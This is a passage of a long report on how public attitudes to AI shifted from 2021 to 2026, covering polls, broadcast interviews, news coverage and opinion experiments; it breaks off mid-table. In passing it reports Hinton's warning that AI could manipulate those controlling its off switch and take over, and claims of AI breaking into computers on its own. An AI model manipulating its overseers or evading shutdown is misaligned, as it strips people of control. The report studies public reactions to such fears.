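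The change was sharpest among French speakers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their acceptance of AI diagnosis fell from 2.75 to 2.33, while that of German speakers fell from 2.76 to 2.63, a drop that could be due to chance. The share of French speakers who wanted only a human to decide on stopping therapy rose from 30% to 56%, and the share of German speakers from 28% to 32%. (The survey had few respondents from the Italian-speaking region.) Both groups live in the same country and had access to the same chatbots, so the chatbots alone can't explain the difference. Baumann and colleagues suspect that newspapers and broadcasters in the two languages presented AI differently, but they did not compare the coverage.

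In Switzerland the least educated people changed their minds most, the reverse of Gallup's pattern. Their acceptance of AI diagnosis fell from 2.68 to 2.40, while university graduates' acceptance barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.92. The two results are compatible because Gallup asked workers whether technology would take their job, while the Swiss survey was about whether a machine should make decisions about people. A graduate may think that a chatbot could do much of her work and for that reason be fairly relaxed about letting one read an X-ray.

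*Public attitudes to data and AI*, from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, compares two online surveys, each of more than 4,200 adults, from the summer of 2022 and August 2023. More people expected AI to have a net negative effect on society in the second survey, although a third of the public now used a chatbot at least once a month. When asked for a word to describe how they felt about AI, people most often chose "scary", "worry" and "unsure". However, UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reported that most were still neutral about its overall effect.

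### What had happened by the time of each survey

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several events in 2023 gave people other reasons to think about AI. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike on 2 May and its actors on 14 July. The strikes were mainly over pay, but both unions also demanded limits on the studios' use of AI.

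MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) provides a starting point from before any of this. The share of Americans who thought AI safe and secure fell from 48% in early November 2022 to 39% in July 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, after the pause letter but before Hinton's departure became public. In order, the events and surveys run as follows:

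| Date | Event | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | | Gallup: 15% worried about becoming obsolete |
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | | Pew Research Center: 37% more concerned than excited |
| 20 Jan–12 Feb 2022 | | Baumann and colleagues, first survey |
| 27 June–18 July 2022 | | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, earlier survey |
| 3–7 Nov 2022 | | MITRE: 48% think AI safe and secure |
| 30 Nov 2022 | ChatGPT released | |
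| 12–18 Dec 2022 | | Pew Research Center: 38% |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| April 2023 | | Rethink Priorities |
| 1 May 2023 | News of Hinton's departure | |
| 2 May 2023 | Writers' strike begins | |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| July 2023 | Actors' strike begins (14 July) | MITRE: 39% |
| 26 July–22 Aug 2023 | | Baumann and colleagues, second survey |
| 31 July–6 Aug 2023 | | Pew Research Center: 52% |
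| 1–23 Aug 2023 | | Gallup: 22% |
| 11–23 Aug 2023 | | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later survey |

ChatGPT had been out for twelve days when Pew's December survey began, so the survey doesn't strictly measure opinion before the launch. But Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports views about the same as a year earlier, so the launch by itself had not yet alarmed many people. Because every other event in the table fell between Pew's second and third surveys, Pew's results can't separate the effect of people trying chatbots from that of the pause letter, Hinton's warnings or the strikes. Experiments are needed to test whether such news changes minds at all.

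The April poll suggests that the warnings had not yet become a daily worry for most Americans. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It also found that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. The polling firm YouGov had found 58% to 61% support, but Rethink Priorities also told its respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement came later, so they can't have influenced these answers. A survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), also found widespread support for slowing AI down.

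This low level of daily worry is compatible with Pew's 52% in August, since people can express concern about something they rarely think about. Opinions were also unsettled enough that a poll's wording could greatly affect its results. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, but a Monmouth University poll that January found 9%. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves and offered fewer answer choices.

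The writers' strike is a clear example of people acting on a worry about future harm. Streaming had already changed how studios paid writers, but the writers wanted rules on AI before studios had replaced many of them with it.

### Harms people already knew about

One could object to calling any of this worry "before harm", because AI had already hurt people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a score American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shop's security camera image. In March 2022 a faked video appeared to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender.

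In November 2022, 78% of Americans were already concerned about malicious uses of AI and 77% about deepfakes (faked but realistic images, video or audio), according to Datanami (2023). It would be odd to call this worry premature.

These older harms are much less likely to have caused the jump in 2023. They were public knowledge by 2022, yet Pew's figure barely moved that year. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* found less concern about malicious use and lack of transparency in November 2022 than in October 2021. Wrongful arrests did not dominate people's view of face recognition either. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, based on the November 2021 survey, found that 46% thought widespread police use of the technology would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad, though about two thirds expected police to use it to watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more than others.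 Known harms did shape opinion, but mostly among people who had heard of them. People who had heard a lot about face recognition were more likely than those who had heard nothing to call its widespread use by police a bad idea.

New harms are harder to dismiss as a cause of the rise in concern, because some appeared between Pew's second and third surveys. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and briefly unsettled the stock market. In June a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had submitted court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone who used a chatbot could also notice made-up facts in its answers. Some of the extra concern in August was probably a response to things people had seen or read about, though no survey shows how much.

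Pew's August 2023 survey partly tests whether concern came from harm people could already see, because it also asked whether AI was currently doing more to help or to hurt in eight areas. In five of them, more people said it helped than hurt, including finding products online (49% to 15%) and doctors' care of patients (37% to 20%). Opinion on policing was about even (24% to 26%), and on customer service it leaned towards harm (28% to 34%). Opinion was heavily negative only on keeping personal information private (10% to 53%). Between a third and a half of people were unsure about each area. If most of the concern had come from visible harm, people should have judged AI's present effects more harshly than this. Privacy is the exception, and Americans had long been uneasy about what companies did with their data.

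Jobs were not among the eight areas. The examples of biased scores, false arrests and faked videos don't involve employment either, so they don't show that people who feared for jobs were reacting to jobs already lost.

### The reasons people gave

In November 2021 Pew asked the 37% of people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. Job loss came first, with 19%. A woman in her 70s asked what people would do to survive once AI had eliminated their jobs. Privacy, surveillance or hacking followed with 16%, and the loss of human connection with 12%. 8% feared that AI would become too powerful, 8% that people would misuse it, 7% that people would rely on it too much and 6% that it would fail or have flaws. Only small shares mentioned human biases built into AI systems.

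A year before ChatGPT, job loss was the most common main reason for concern about AI, but only 7% of all adults gave it (19% of the 37% who leaned towards concern). This is a low estimate of how many feared for jobs, because Pew asked only people who leaned towards concern, and asked only for their main reason.

Pollsters in 2023 mostly gave people a list of possible concerns about AI. In MITRE's July poll, 80% of Americans worried about its use in cyberattacks and 78% about its use in identity theft, according to PC Gamer's *A new survey finds the public are growing increasingly wary of AI*. In Britain that August, 45% feared that AI would take people's jobs, 35% that it would weaken creativity and problem-solving, and 34% that humans would lose control of it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought the widespread recognition of threats to humanity's survival probably reflected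 publicity in the preceding months.

These figures can't be compared with the 19% from 2021, because people in that survey named job loss unprompted. Without a repeat of Pew's open question, nobody knows whether job loss became a more common reason for concern or stayed equally common while more people became concerned. Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the most likely to worry about it day to day, and that this expectation was more closely linked to worry than a belief that AI might cause extinction. Its researchers suggested that job loss and other everyday harms may be easier to picture than the end of humanity, but they had not asked respondents which harms they had in mind.

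## What interviews, news reports and late-night shows said about AI, 2014 to 2026

In two prominent television interviews about AI, in 2014 and 2023, the guests warned mainly that machines might one day overpower people. Jobs came up briefly or not at all. By 2025 the comedian Jon Stewart had attacked AI as a threat to workers, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted very high unemployment. These broadcasts are not representative of what people saw and read, and a study of thousands of news articles found a different balance of topics.

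### Hawking in 2014 and Hinton in 2023

On 15 June 2014 John Oliver, host of HBO's comedy programme Last Week Tonight, showed an interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking, which Salon (2014) found by turns funny and "mind rattling". Oliver read out Hawking's warning that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and asked whether this was a scientific argument or "the pitch for an amazing movie". Hawking replied that AI could become a real danger because it could "design improvements to itself and outsmart us all" (Business Insider, *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver*).

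In Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, Oliver asked why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot, and Hawking said, "You would lose." Oliver also asked why he couldn't just unplug it. Hawking answered with a story in which scientists ask an intelligent computer whether there is a God. The computer replies, "There is now," and lightning fuses the plug so that nobody can turn it off. In the interview's subtitles, the exchange about AI takes less than two of the seven and a half minutes, and neither man mentions jobs.

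Nine years later, Scott Pelley put the same objection about switching AI off to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had left Google that spring. Hinton said that AI systems would be able to manipulate the people in charge of the switch. The interview aired on 8 October 2023 on 60 Minutes, CBS's Sunday news magazine. CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) gives a transcript of an updated repeat.

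When Pelley asked about the risks, Hinton began with work. He feared "a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much" because machines did what they used to do. In the broadcast version, Pelley didn't ask which people, how many or how soon, and moved on in his narration to fake news, biased hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. He pressed much harder on loss of control. When Hinton said that humanity must not get AI wrong, Pelley asked why, and Hinton answered that the machines might take over. Pelley asked whether he meant take over from humanity, and why they would want to. "I'm not saying it will happen," Hinton said, but he thought it unclear whether people could stop AI systems from ever wanting to. The follow-up questions showed how uncertain Hinton was about a takeover, but his remark about unemployment stayed vague. CBS edits its interviews, though, so Pelley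 may have asked more than viewers saw.

The programme had 9.68 million viewers, according to The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023), or about 3% of Americans. An early count in TVLine's *Ratings* put the audience at 9.4 million, the largest that night for anything except sport. Many viewers had probably tuned in for football. A game had run late on CBS just before, and the programme's rating among adults under 50 was more than double that of the previous Sunday. The total was not unusual for 60 Minutes, which had averaged close to nine million viewers a week the season before, according to Fortune (2023).

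Hinton's interview came two months after the Pew survey that found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, so it can't have caused that year's jump in concern. However, he had been giving other interviews since the spring.

### Jon Stewart on AI and work, April 2024

On 1 April 2024, Jon Stewart opened The Daily Show, the satirical Comedy Central news programme he had returned to hosting, with a long monologue about AI that focused mainly on jobs. He built his argument from clips of other people talking, which TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI 'Bait and Switch'* describes in detail.

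Stewart first showed technology executives predicting that AI would cure diseases and help with climate change, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling it more profound than fire or electricity. He asked what people were using it for now, and showed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta praising an AI program that helps to make toast. Then he showed executives describing smaller workforces as a benefit, one of whom used the phrase "without the tax of more people". Earlier technologies had also come with promises of a life without drudgery, Stewart said, "and the reality is they come for our jobs". He ended with clips of six presidents, from George H. W. Bush to Joe Biden, promising that displaced workers could retrain.

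The clips are good evidence of what some executives hoped for, since they said it themselves, but weak evidence about employment, because managing with fewer people is harder than wanting to. The montage of presidents addressed a better supported complaint, that people who lose their jobs often don't get the new work.

Stewart also mocked AI as trivial while warning that it would replace people. *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story*, The A.V. Club's review of the episode, makes both complaints, calling AI no better than a human at anything and accusing its makers of trying to cut off parts of the workforce. Both can be right, because an employer might accept worse work from a cheaper machine. But the less AI can do, the fewer jobs it threatens, and Stewart did not say how capable he thought it was.

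Stewart's previous show had been on Apple's streaming service. In the same Daily Show episode as his AI monologue, he told Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, that Apple had asked him not to interview her (Morris, 2024, *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence*). He said Apple wouldn't have allowed the monologue either. The clip had a million views in less than half a day, according to iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip*, which mentioned Apple's refusal in its headline.

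### Amodei's forecast and how it spread

In *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published by the news site Axios on 28 May, Amodei made the best-known forecast of job losses from AI. He said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He described a future in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year", the budget balances and a fifth of people have no job. He said AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" the danger.

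The forecast range, 10% to 20% unemployment, is very wide. American unemployment was 4.2% that month, in a labour force of about 170 million, so a 10% rate would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work and a 20% rate about 27 million more. A 10% rate would match the worst month after the 2008 financial crisis, and a 20% rate would exceed anything since the 1930s, including the spring of 2020. The forecast runs until May 2030, and it will be hard to check even then, because Axios gave no calculation behind the numbers and no definition of an entry-level white-collar job.

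Axios listed cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike as signs that companies were already cutting back. Of the three, it quoted only CrowdStrike giving AI as a reason. American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so 8,000 cuts are no evidence of a national trend. Axios also cited Anthropic research that found people were still using AI mainly to help them do a job.

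Amodei told Axios that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen". Most already knew the general idea, since 64% of American adults had told Pew in 2024 that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but he may have been right that few expected it within five years.

Other outlets soon made the forecast sound firmer or larger. On the same day, Morris (2025) told Fortune's readers that their fears about AI taking jobs were "absolutely correct", although a prediction from one executive could not confirm them. The next day, CNN posted a short clip, *AI entrepreneur warns of potential future job losses* (2025), and wrote in its longer headline that AI could wipe out "all" entry-level white-collar jobs. CNN correctly gave the figure as half in its articles about the interview.

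The clip came from an interview with Anderson Cooper, which CNN broadcast on the evening of 29 May. Amodei told him that AI was about "as good as a smart college student" at summarising documents, writing reports from several sources and writing code. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* reports that he had no exact timetable. Amodei said that about 60% of people using Anthropic's AI used it to help with their work and 40% used it to do the work for them, and that the second share was growing. He advised ordinary people to learn to use AI.

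In the CNN article *Why this leading AI CEO is warning*, Duffy reported that some researchers expected AI to take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that others expected progress to slow once companies ran out of good training data. The economist Anton Korinek sided with Amodei. He wrote that the economy had always created new jobs, but that this time intelligent machines would be able to do the new jobs too.

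Duffy also quoted the futurist Tracey Follows, who called the warning partly truth-telling and partly reputation management, market positioning and an attempt to influence policy. Her suspicion is reasonable, because a company that sells AI gains when people think its products are powerful enough to replace staff. But Amodei had also suggested a tax on AI companies, perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, which would cost his own company money. Neither the commercial incentive nor the tax proposal is evidence of whether the forecast is right.

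Cooper interviewed Amodei again for 60 Minutes on 16 November 2025. Amodei repeated his forecast about jobs, which nobody could yet verify, now with a horizon of five years. He worried that AI would affect jobs more broadly and quickly than earlier technologies had. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* records harder questioning than Hinton had faced on jobs, including the charges that Amodei was an alarmist who exaggerated risks to help his business and that Anthropic's precautions were "safety theater". He replied that people could already verify some of his claims while others depended on the future, and that "we're not always gonna be right".

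Three days later, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, dismissed the interview as "AI doomerism" and objected that he wanted regulation that suited Anthropic because the company could afford it.

By the following spring Amodei himself was "changing the narrative" on jobs, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. That July his head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

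### A podcast lesson and a chat show

Stewart also interviewed Hinton at length on his podcast, The Weekly Show. He recorded the episode, "AI: What Could Go Wrong?", on 8 October 2025 and released it the next day, according to The Singju Post's transcript. In the interview he was more of a pupil than a critic. Stewart asked whether he himself had moved up from the beginners' class in neural networks, and Hinton compared him to "the smart student in the front row who doesn't know anything" but asks good questions, in a passage reproduced in Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Stewart's monologue had shown executives in clips of a few seconds that he chose, whereas Hinton could explain what he meant and Stewart could ask again when he didn't follow.

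Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared on NBC's Tonight Show with Jimmy Fallon on 8 December 2025. It was his first appearance on a traditional late-night show, according to LateNighter's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman to Sit With Fallon, Marking Late-Night TV Debut*. Fallon's first question was "What is ChatGPT?" Altman said during the interview that more than 800 million people were using it every week.

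Altman talked about learning anything, doing work faster and asking ChatGPT whether his baby son was developing normally. He said people had written to OpenAI to say they had typed in their symptoms and were now cured. Fallon didn't ask whether a doctor had confirmed any of this, or how often ChatGPT gets medical questions wrong. When Fallon asked, "What are we worried about?", Altman mentioned the speed of change, misuse and upheaval in jobs, but Fallon didn't ask which jobs he meant. Altman also said that things had "gone really well so far".

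LateNighter's *Sam Altman's Tonight Show Spot Offers Introduction, Not Interrogation* called the appearance "a cultural onboarding" and noted that even Johnny Carson, who hosted the same programme until 1992, used to challenge his more controversial guests. TechRadar's *Sam Altman tells Jimmy Fallon that AI is the 'equalizing force'* called Altman's case eloquent but said the setting left no room for privacy, the ownership of training material or the finances of AI companies. Viewers don't expect Fallon to cross-examine his guests, and his open question did give Altman the chance to talk about jobs, but it also let Altman decide how much to say, and he said very little.

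On the same day, GZERO Media (2025) released a long interview in which Hinton told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that AI could wipe out millions of jobs. The two men disagreed about AI, but the formats also made a difference, since Bremmer's programme was about the risks and Fallon had to cover them in a few friendly minutes.

### Stewart again, autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, jobs were only one of several complaints about AI in Stewart's monologues. On 21 September he criticised President Trump's enthusiasm for AI. He showed clips of officials and Fox News presenters dismissing worries that data centres were using up resources, that AI would take workers' jobs and that AI systems were breaking into other computers on their own. Then he asked, "What if I told you the AI name wasn't Claude but Pedro?" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model.) The next clips showed the same people accusing immigrants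 of taking resources and jobs, according to The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* (2026).

If the clips are fair, the joke exposes a double standard. It doesn't show that either AI or immigrants take jobs, and someone could consistently dismiss both fears. *Jon Stewart Pauses After He Mocks Trump's Relationship With His Kids* (Foutch, 2026) reported that the studio audience responded most strongly to a different joke, which started with AI and turned to the president's family.

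Two weeks later, on 5 October, Stewart returned to the method of his 2024 segment. He set clips of the heads of Meta, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia predicting an end to poverty, disease and drudgery beside clips of them stammering when asked about jobs or the future of humanity. But his main target was Trump's decision, after meeting AI executives, to let the companies regulate themselves despite talk of a 10% to 25% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Stewart asked why the country couldn't slow down, and Republican politicians in his clips answered that China would win. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he wanted them to be American, and Stewart suggested having none. Stewart then argued with a computer-generated version of Jolly, the cuddly mascot of Meta's AI assistant, which wanted power of attorney over him, according to The A.V. Club's *Jon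 Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* (2026).

### Which risks news articles covered

Famous broadcasts are a poor guide to everyday news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used 41 AI-related terms to search a large database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated, and managed to download 42,853 of them. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported effects of AI, summarise each negative effect and sort the summaries into categories.

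About 38% of the downloaded articles, 16,312 in 27 countries, reported at least one negative effect. The shares below are of those articles and add up to more than 100% because one article could report several risks.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | lost jobs, political deception, unstable financial markets |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | breaches of privacy, discrimination, copyright |
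| Cognitive | 14.2% | relying on AI too much, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | sexual images of real people, help with making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | use of energy and water |

Within the societal group, economic risks appeared in 25.3% of the articles, three and a half times as many as existential risks. Hinton's 60 Minutes interview had nearly the opposite emphasis, with one sentence on unemployment and several exchanges on a machine takeover. Economic risks include financial instability as well as job losses, so probably less than a quarter of the articles mentioned jobs.

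The study doesn't separate predictions from events. It counts an article warning that AI might replace lawyers in the same way as one about a company that had replaced its call centre with AI. Its results therefore can't show whether reporters were writing about job losses before any had happened or describing losses they had found.

Societal risks were the most covered type of risk in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa, with North America (50.9%) close to the average. Outlets in the Middle East covered dangerous or abusive content more than outlets elsewhere did, at 15.6% of articles. Coverage of existential risks was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least common in Africa. The search included only English-language articles, so the results for Africa, Asia and the Middle East leave out much of what people there read.

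The risks that outlets mentioned also varied with their politics, though only modestly for most risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. Left-leaning outlets were more than three times as likely to mention the environment (2.4% against 0.7%). Outlets rated as politically neutral reported fewer risks of nearly every kind than those at either end of the political spectrum. In Europe, left-wing outlets stood out for mentioning privacy, discrimination and other legal risks (52.1% of their articles), but they supplied only 2.5% of the European sample.

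Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from downloading about three quarters of the articles they wanted, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. They also compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 summaries and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Errors of that size could easily produce the two-point gap between left and right on existential risk, but not the gap between economic and existential risks.

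### How many people late-night television reaches

CBS announced in July 2025 that it was cancelling Stephen Colbert's Late Show, and broadcast the last edition on 21 May 2026. That day the political scientist Meredith Conroy told The New Republic that the era of "appointment television" was over. She said viewers now watched clips afterwards, and each host had a small, loyal audience instead of a large, mixed one. She thought politics had played a part in the cancellation, because CBS had new owners, but ratings were falling even for Jimmy Fallon, the least political of the hosts.

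The change affects who hears about AI, as well as how many people do. Late-night shows used to reach people who paid little attention to politics and came across it by accident, as when Bill Clinton played the saxophone on Arsenio Hall's show in 1992. Conroy doubted that the shows still had those viewers. The Daily Show never depended on them as much. Research found that its audience was mostly people who already followed the news closely, so many viewers of Stewart's monologues about AI had probably heard the arguments before.

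Online clips make up for some of the lost viewers, but nobody knows how many. A television rating estimates the average number of people watching a programme, while an online "view" may last a few seconds, and one person can account for several. The million views of Stewart's 2024 clip therefore can't be compared directly with the 9.68 million people who watched Hinton.

Television news has held up better. In the 2025–26 season, which included Amodei's interview, 60 Minutes averaged 9.1 million viewers, up from 8.3 million the year before, according to Barrett Media. It also had 2.5 billion online views. Three years earlier it had 15 million online views a week, or fewer than 800 million a year, though the two counts may not cover the same websites.

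## Whether interviews and news coverage change opinions about AI

People who have just read or watched a warning about AI tend to give more worried answers. The changes are mostly modest, and researchers usually measure them within minutes. It is much less clear whether the worry lasts, or whether news coverage caused the rise in concern that polls recorded in 2023. In experiments, forecasts of job loss have had only a small effect on worry, perhaps because most people already expected job losses.

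### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think important. If a network runs a story about AI every night for a month and more viewers then name AI as a national problem, that is agenda-setting, even if nobody has come to think worse of AI. Framing is the effect of presenting the same subject in one way instead of another. If one newspaper describes a chatbot as help for overworked nurses and another describes the same chatbot as a threat to nurses' jobs, the two papers' readers may form different opinions of it.

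There is little evidence on whether news coverage makes people see AI as an important national issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often people searched online for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that those stories drew attention to regulation, but people can look up a subject without thinking it is one of the country's main problems.

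In June 2025 the same researchers drew on a survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. So two and a half years of heavy coverage had not made AI a leading issue, although someone afraid of losing work to AI might well have answered "unemployment".

Framing is easier to study because researchers can write two versions of a text and randomly assign people to read one. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports that Americans who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about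 AI and the environment made Americans more optimistic about AI's environmental effects and less keen on regulating it. Only about 12% of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used experiments like these, while nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys.

### Before-and-after studies

The simplest way to test whether a news item changes opinions is a before-and-after study, which asks people the same questions before and after they see the item, with no comparison group. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested seven real items this way. It recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each item to 50 of them. They rated their concern about AI as a threat to human existence from 0 to 10, and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction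 within a century.

| Item | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 1.5 | about 8 |
| CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell | 1.5 | 9 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus of New York University | 1.3 | 9 |
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI to be shut down | 1.3 | 11 |
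| Time article on uncontrollable AI | 1.3 | about 4 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton's warning | 0.9 | about 4 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | 0.7 | about 8 |

Concern rose after every item, but the study can't show how much of the rise the items caused. Participants answered several questions about human extinction, watched a warning about AI and then answered the same questions again, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Thinking about the subject for ten minutes might also raise concern by itself. A control group that watched an unrelated video between the two sets of questions would have helped to separate these effects. The Observatory also repeated the questions immediately, so nobody knows whether the rise lasted even a few days.

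The ranking of the items is even less reliable. If individual changes in concern had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, as large as the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive, because over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content, and a report on the White House's response is milder than a professor's call for a pause.

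One of the Observatory's results avoids most of these problems because people answered the question before they saw anything. When asked to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, 6.9% of people mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory thought news coverage of ChatGPT might explain the increase. The increase could equally be due to people using ChatGPT, which at least 80% of each April group had heard of.

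Nearly three years later, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same design with a live audience at Harvard. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions.

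The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently strip humanity of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 54 (61%) chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. Social pressure could, because the speaker had just spent an hour making his case, and anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it.

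Newcomers seemed easiest to persuade. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might well have decided that they had known little. About half of the roughly 180 people in the hall are also missing from the results, and Kestin and Soares were measuring the effect of their own event, where one was the speaker and the other the moderator.

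In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read "Doomsday", a packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The researchers calculated that the answers about jobs were about seven times as likely if the packet had no effect on those views as if it had one. An article about layoffs might have had more effect, but fear of AI doesn't seem to spread automatically from one subject to another.

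### Experiments on wording and on extinction

A randomised experiment solves many of these problems, because researchers assign people by chance to see different material and then compare the groups. Everyone answers the same questions in the same weeks, so the questions and the news should affect all the groups alike. Participants may still guess what the researchers want to hear, but the researchers can compare their answers with another group's.

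Hou and colleagues' study was mainly an experiment of this kind on humanlike language. Critics have long complained that saying AI "thinks" or "decides" makes people overestimate it, and that this feeds fears about jobs. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Netflix and Amazon. Half of the packets used humanlike language and half did not. For example, the humanlike version included a statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

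Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it would replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared how much each group's answers changed. With the two technologies combined, the evidence on 12 of 13 measures favoured no meaningful difference between the humanlike and the plainer wording. It was inconclusive on whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

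These results apply to careful readers, since the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. They also don't rule out a gradual effect from years of reading about machines described as wanting things. Still, 97 people changed their minds about AI after reading about catastrophe, while a change of vocabulary barely affected 718 people, so the subject of a warning probably matters more than whether it describes AI as a person.

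In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested another complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant outside the control group saw five headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation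 and lost jobs. The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with people who saw none.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
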